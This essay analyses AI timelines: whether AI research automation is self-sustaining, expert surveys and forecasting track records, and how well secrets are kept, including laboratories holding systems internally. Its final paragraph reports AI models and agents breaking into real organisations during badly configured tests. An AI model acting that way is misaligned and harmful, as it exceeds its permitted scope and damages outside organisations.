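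OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, and they had to step in on many of the shorter tasks described earlier. Another OpenAI chart, discussed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that the company's median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

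Measures of AI's effect on productivity vary a lot. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before automating all of it.

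Faster coding can also leave people with more code to check. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If review used to take 10% of the time on a project and AI did everything else instantly, the project could go at most ten times faster.

Tests by outsiders show more clearly where AI falls short. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result supports Erdil's view that research takes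 more than programming.

METR found a different weakness by testing AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where progress is easy to measure. Contributors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% takes a person about sixteen hours and costs about $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that don't work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their contributions were small and their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If this happens in other areas of research, running many more agents would add much less to R than the simple model assumes.

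### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. People still do much of the research, so R doesn't yet rise in proportion to A. Let m be the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%. Progress then accelerates without growth in staff or chips only if

(a/b) × m > 1

The fully automated case has m = 1. To estimate m for today's systems, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

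1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so they set a/b at 1. A doubling of software must therefore at least double research effort.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a system's score by about 4.5 points.
3. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, spreading it over those 16 points gives only 9% a point, which makes m about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the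 range in METR's survey, would be about 4% a point.

They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The conclusion depends heavily on the first step. They list several other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each gives a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | a/b | Research gain needed per point |
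|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early training stage, small systems) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (early training stage, largest systems) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough, but 4% would not. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, though. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort for the same progress means a lower a/b.

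An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had raised productivity by 30% and the next eight had tripled it, the total increase would still be about fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15% a point, which is roughly at the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calculation a very loose first draft and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

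Anthropic has said it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. If METR's later estimate of a doubled pace is right and that pace lasts, ten years of progress at the old speed will take five. A doubled pace would not prove that AI research can sustain its own acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and computing power have also been growing. Epoch AI estimates that leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year.

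An experiment could separate these causes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

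## Surveys and forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Asking people is the most common way to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, run the best-known series of surveys. They ask researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the newest survey, the researchers gave even odds of this by 2042. But when asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave even odds by 2098.

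### Who answered

In the first survey, in 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In December 2024 they sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people they had invited by mistake left 1,580. They published the results in September 2026. The figures for this latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio.

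| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Survey respondents' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time of ChatGPT's release. The newest answers are already out of date, because respondents gave them before most of the recent growth in AI's time horizons.

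According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. This could affect the results a lot. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at two general AI conferences and one on human-level AI. Every forecast depended significantly on which conference a person attended, and people at the human-level AI conference expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it.

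In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar complaint about an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is achievable within their careers.

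Opinion hasn't always moved towards earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers who had not taken part before gave even odds that machines would collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. That was close to the 2016 result, although this definition was easier to meet. But among people who answered both surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

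### Two questions whose answers don't fit together

AI Impacts defines "full automation of labor" as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. As with high-level machine intelligence, the definition can be met even if no employer uses the machines. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

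Yet it has been at least 56 years later in every survey. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's two answers can't both be right. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before answering the occupation question, people had considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in general. Respondents may also have been thinking about when hospitals would actually replace their surgeons, although the question didn't ask about that. Either way, many of them seem not to have had a settled date in mind before they saw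 the question.

The wording had much less effect on the early part of the forecast. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the dates given a 50% chance. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers take an early arrival seriously than it is for any particular median.

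One way to deal with the conflict is to give both questions equal weight. Fitting a log-normal curve through each pair of dates from 2023 and combining the curves gives even odds in about 2069. Assuming the same spread, the answers from December 2024 give about 2060. Anyone who quotes 2042 alone is using the earlier of two answers from the same survey, which is almost twenty years before the combined date.

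### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also vary how people state their forecasts, asking some for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and others for the chance that it happens within a given number of years. A consistent person would describe the same curve either way, but people asked for probabilities have tended to imply later dates. Someone asked to name a year for 50% has to accept that the chance gets that high at some point, while someone asked for the chance within twenty years can choose a low number.

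Each respondent gives only three points on a curve, so the analysts must fill in the rest. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps that require judgement, first fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves.

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50, but doesn't say when she thinks the chance will reach 50%. A log-normal curve through her two answers puts that point 94 years away, and a Weibull curve, another common choice for waiting times, puts it 82 years away. Both curves would be wrong if she believes the chance will never reach 50%, as she may.

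The method used to combine the answers can make a bigger difference. If three researchers have medians 10, 20 and 200 years away, the middle one is 20 years and the average is 77. Averaging their probabilities year by year gives even odds after about 28 years, assuming each has a log-normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. AI Impacts averages probabilities this way, so its published dates describe a pooled curve and may not match the view of a typical researcher.

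### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

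The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance then reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about seven years after the date that people usually quote.

Under the panel's definition, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. High-level machine intelligence is stricter in most respects, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel gave a later date for what looks like an easier target, so the definitions can't explain the difference between 2042 and 2050. The two groups also contain different kinds of people, and the panel's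 question depends on its members agreeing.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll's definition of AGI required only that a system handle a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. A poll this small is weak evidence about the whole field, but it suggests that researchers looking at the same systems could disagree for years about whether AGI had arrived.

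The institute has also misdescribed one of its own results. In an earlier round, it asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because a panellist who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of her colleagues to describe it as rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

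Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time. The site's forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five years away, according to Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*. Most of the fall happened in about four years, moving the expected date from about 2070 to about 2030. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours describes a similar trend in all five groups it reviewed, and considers none of them especially reliable.

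The date then moved later again. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The forecast for "weakly general" AI, a separate question, was August 2028. The dates are four years apart partly because the harder question includes a robotics test, assembling a complicated model car. A forecaster who expects AI to automate all office work in 2029 could therefore still give a date in the 2030s for the harder question.

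### Ninety-five old predictions

These dates would deserve more trust if similar ones had proved accurate in the past. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, and found that 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year given with even odds. He kept the original date for predictions about something slightly below or above human level. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could describe either a range or a deadline.

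The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts, of which 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. For non-experts, the share was 13 out of 33 (39%). They also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts added no apparent value and might be making the same mistakes as the people whose predictions had failed.

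They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be mistaken. In a 2016 post for AI Impacts, Grace pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each forecaster arrived at a date, and they agreed that the finding rested on an error. AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession and found that people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Walsh asked experts and non-experts the same question and found that the experts' dates were typically decades later.

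Even with correct labels, the sample would have been too small to show that the two groups were alike. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, a difference of less than about twenty percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The clustering doesn't depend on the faulty column, since 34 of all 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. But people who think AI is two centuries away have little reason to publish a date, so the collection probably leaves many of them out. The failed predictions are also a biased sample, because a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 22 years.

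A better reason to distrust these dates is that the forecasters had almost no way to learn from their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive has neither advantage. The same research suggests that it would help to break the forecast into smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

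In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier over eight years. If AI were always twenty years away, as the old joke says, the date would have moved about eight years later. The newest forecast, 18 years ahead, falls within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, but the researchers reached it by steadily shortening a much longer forecast.

### How recent forecasts have done

Several prominent groups of forecasters have been too cautious in their smaller, recent predictions about AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025, and the specialists in the field gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

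Progress soon surprised the institute's 2026 panel too. At the start of the spring round, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours. Most of the progress that the forecasters had expected over about eight months had appeared within three weeks.

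Their longer forecasts look even more cautious. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months as it grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then about every 34 months as it grew to 8 hours by the middle of 2030. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling about every 15 months for that second stretch. Recent estimates of the actual doubling time are about four months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power or data, but for their forecast to be right, it would have had to begin almost at once.

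Other forecasters did better. The website AI Digest invited people to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public attention to AI for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, taken together, their forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a view of the future similar to that of *AI 2027*, so it probably attracted people who follow AI closely.

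### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has checked its own scenario against events. It first estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario has AI surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen in March 2028, and at 75%, around November 2027.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published. He still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

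Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a new date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026, his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They admitted that their original method had a huge weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding.

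The November change was much larger and followed METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

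The earlier grades could still be right, because they covered several measures of progress since the scenario began, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, this speed-up grows quickly in 2027, so a small lead on this measure could soon matter more than a poor average over the previous year.

But METR's estimate applies to one company and is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at 1.3 most of the lead over the scenario would disappear. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they didn't expect these to change the main conclusion.

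The acceleration surprised even people with very short timelines. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such a development a chance of about 4%. Thezvi still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people were belatedly reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, some of the November changes reflect forecasters' slowness to update more than new developments in the laboratories.

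Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about once in every 25 cases, so one such event doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. Testing calibration requires many independent questions, but questions about AI are usually related. One unexpected improvement in training could raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so ten missed forecasts might result from a single mistake. People also remember surprises more readily than predictions that came true.

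These records still help predict the next benchmark result. If a panel has underestimated AI's progress several times, progress will probably be somewhat faster than it forecasts next. It is less clear how much to adjust a forecast for transformative AI, which also depends on how test scores translate into scientific and economic change. The Olympiad result and METR's horizons don't test that link, and AI Digest's forecasters show that someone can predict benchmarks correctly and still misjudge what follows from them.

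Forecasts of late arrival are also much harder to test than forecasts of early arrival. Someone who predicts 2027 will know within about a year whether she was right, but someone who predicts 2100 could be badly wrong and see no clear sign of it for decades. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to two views, one with a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and the other with a 2% chance. Her credence in the first view should fall from 50% to 29% if 2027 passes without one, and rise to 97% if one arrives.

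## What has been kept secret in the past, and what laboratories hold back now

The reader in that last example can learn from what happens in 2027 only if she hears about it. Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher that November and says nothing until the following summer. She would think the year had been uneventful and lower her credence in the view that had turned out to be right. How much this should worry her depends on how well people have kept comparable secrets, and on how far AI companies' private systems are ahead of the publicly known ones.

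### The argument that there will be no alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will never be a clear sign that AGI is near. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, but most observers estimate it from what they know themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky reasoned that if Wright and Fermi were this wrong about their own work, people further from it had little hope of predicting a breakthrough.

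Neither man was hiding anything when he made his forecast, so these examples mainly show that insiders get surprised too. Secrecy starts to matter later, once insiders can see how to do the job and outsiders can't. Yudkowsky says Fermi had reached that point by the last three months.

The "fire alarm" in Yudkowsky's argument comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10%. Yudkowsky thinks the students in the second group were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He expected the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, and to remain disputable until the end.

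He had once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. He concluded that their long forecasts weren't based on any model. That seems too strong, because researchers may be unsure what AI will be able to do in two years and still have good reason to think AGI is much further away.

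Nine years later, he looks partly right. The researchers in the Cybernews poll couldn't agree on whether AGI already existed. But he also expected that respectable people would be too embarrassed to say even "ten years" until AGI was very near, and the heads of AI companies have been giving dates two or three years away since early 2025. Either AGI is close or people stopped being embarrassed sooner than he expected. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, a later statement from the research institute he co-founded, concludes that governments that want to intervene will have to do so before they know how much time is left.

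Critics replied that the absence of visible signs is still weak evidence that no secret project exists. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that some laboratory is secretly within months of AGI. She thinks such a project would have a 60% chance of showing no outward sign for a year. Without a project, she thinks she would have a 95% chance of seeing no sign, with the other 5% covering false alarms. After a quiet year, her estimate should fall from 2% to 1.3%. If a hidden project had only a 10% chance of staying invisible, it should fall to 0.2%. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger if large projects can usually be kept secret.

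### Four secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom didn't know what they were making. *Life* magazine estimated after the war that a few dozen people in the country had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand more had known that it involved atoms. But security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk, and in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article about a forbidden city in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Even so, most Americans knew nothing about the project until August 1945.

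In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet nuclear physicist serving as an air force lieutenant. While reading in a library, he noticed that scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which had been one of the most active subjects in physics. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one "without delay". Soviet spies in Britain had already sent similar warnings.

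His inference worked because the silence was new. It would be much harder to repeat with AI companies, which already publish less than they used to and have ordinary commercial reasons for it. Silence from one of them would be weak evidence that it was hiding something extraordinary.

Britain kept the Colossus computers secret for far longer. Engineers built these electronic machines to help break a German teleprinter cipher, and the first began work in early 1944 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. After the war the authorities dismantled most of the ten machines, and their designer, Tommy Flowers, burned his drawings on orders. For about thirty years, many historians called the American ENIAC, finished in 1945, the first electronic computer. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park at its height, but only a few hundred worked with Colossus.

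At GCHQ, the intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, James Ellis realised in 1970 that two people could exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way of doing this in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea, public-key cryptography, in 1976, about six years after Ellis had it. Three researchers at MIT published a version of Cocks's method soon afterwards. Because of these publications, the technique was already protecting payments on the internet when GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, 27 years after Ellis's discovery.

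In a more recent case, from heavy industry, Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML had managed this before, and its chief executive had said in April 2025 that China would need many years. According to Reuters, the Chinese team had finished the prototype early in 2025, and some of its members worked under false names. But the machine had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. The secret came out less than a year after the prototype was finished, and well before the machine was of any use.

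The two British secrets lasted for decades because the few people who understood them were bound by the Official Secrets Act and used to keeping quiet. The secrets also didn't need to have visible effects. When Cocks solved his problem, nothing changed outside GCHQ's offices. Transformative AI couldn't stay hidden for long, because by definition it would change the world. A project might conceal the system while building it and using it for its own research, but large-scale use would reveal it. The Manhattan Project is a closer comparison, since it stayed fairly secret for three years until the bombing of Hiroshima made it public.

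### A formula for leaks

The physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he assumed that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in any given year, on purpose or by accident. In its simplest form, the chance that N people will expose it within t years is

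P = 1 − e^(−Npt)

Npt is the expected number of leaks, and P is the chance of at least one. Grimes put p at about 4 in a million. A project with 1,000 people would then have 0.02 expected leaks in five years and a 2% chance of exposure. A project the size of the Manhattan Project, with 125,000 people, would have 1.5 expected leaks in three years and a 78% chance of exposure.

Grimes's own equation gives about 70% for the larger project. He calculates the chance that anybody leaks in a year, which can't be more than 1, and then uses that figure as the expected number of leaks. This makes almost no difference for small groups, but it gives wrong answers for very large ones. By his equation, a secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

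Both versions depend on who counts as knowing the secret. If only the thousand or so people who had heard that the Manhattan Project involved atoms could have exposed it, the chance of exposure over three years falls from 78% to 1%. The result also depends on what counts as exposure, since Stalin learned the secret but nearly everyone else did not.

To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed secrets: the American National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The NSA had 30,000 staff and PRISM lasted about six years, which gives his figure of 4 in a million. Tuskegee gives almost the same value. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, sixty times as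 high. Grimes used the lowest of the three values to favour the conspirators.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) doubts that these three cases can support a general rate, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. If four other secrets as large as PRISM had lasted just as long without a leak, the estimate of p would fall to about one in a million. The three cases are also very different. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, for example, while Edward Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal PRISM.

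Another of his objections implies that secrets are more likely to leak than Grimes estimated. Grimes counted everyone who worked for the institution, although far fewer people could have found out. If only 1,000 of the NSA's staff could have known about PRISM, p is thirty times higher, and the chance that a 1,000-person project is exposed within five years rises from 2% to 44%.

| Group | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 245 in a million |
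|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 5 years | 0.5% | 2% | 71% |
| 125,000 people for 3 years | 31% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 9,000 people for 30 years | 24% | 66% | almost 100% |

The last row uses roughly the number of people who worked at Bletchley Park and the number of years they kept its secret. At the FBI rate, its staff would have leaked about 66 times, so that rate can't apply to every institution. Hagen also points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret, because people may not believe it. Some of Bletchley's veterans may well have told somebody without the secret becoming public.

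Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that for groups whose members gradually die, the calculated chance of exposure rose and then fell, as though an exposed secret could become secret again. The error did not affect groups of constant size, such as those in the table. Grimes accepted the point and used a corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but kept the old value of p. The journal's editor defended the estimate of p by saying that there had been none before.

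AI companies probably leak more than wartime codebreakers did, because their employees change jobs often and talk to journalists, and no official secrets law covers most of them. But a hidden project wouldn't need to stay secret for thirty years. As Hagen notes, a secret only has to last until the people behind it have what they want. Even at the FBI rate, a 1,000-person project would have a 78% chance of going a year without a leak.

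Very small groups are even less likely to be exposed. Ross observes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments from leaks cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Twenty people working for five years, like the small team that Byrnes thinks could build a brain-like AI, would have a 0.04% chance of exposure at Grimes's rate and 2.4% at the FBI rate. But the formula covers only leaks by insiders, and a larger project would also have to hide its chips and data centres.

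### Systems that only their makers can use

An AI company can operate publicly and still keep its best system secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) for the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems this way first, and never to release some of them.

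A company might have two reasons not to sell an AI system that can do the work of AI researchers. The system may be worth more to the company than to any customer, because it helps build the next one, and selling it would let rivals use it to catch up. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so outsiders may see nothing of the systems that come before it.

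The public evidence on how long companies keep systems to themselves is thin, as Stix and colleagues admit. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024.

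Sometimes a company announces what a system can do long before anyone else can try it. In July 2025 OpenAI said an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it had no plans to release the model in the following months, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı*.

OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in autumn 2026. In September it said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model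 had attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Outsiders could check some of this work without access to the model. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check. But nobody outside the company could give the model a new problem or find out how well it does at anything except mathematics. OpenAI gave no release date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model was still unreleased at the end of October, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026).

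The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about publication has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

Companies have also taken time to disclose accidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The full accounts came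 out on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

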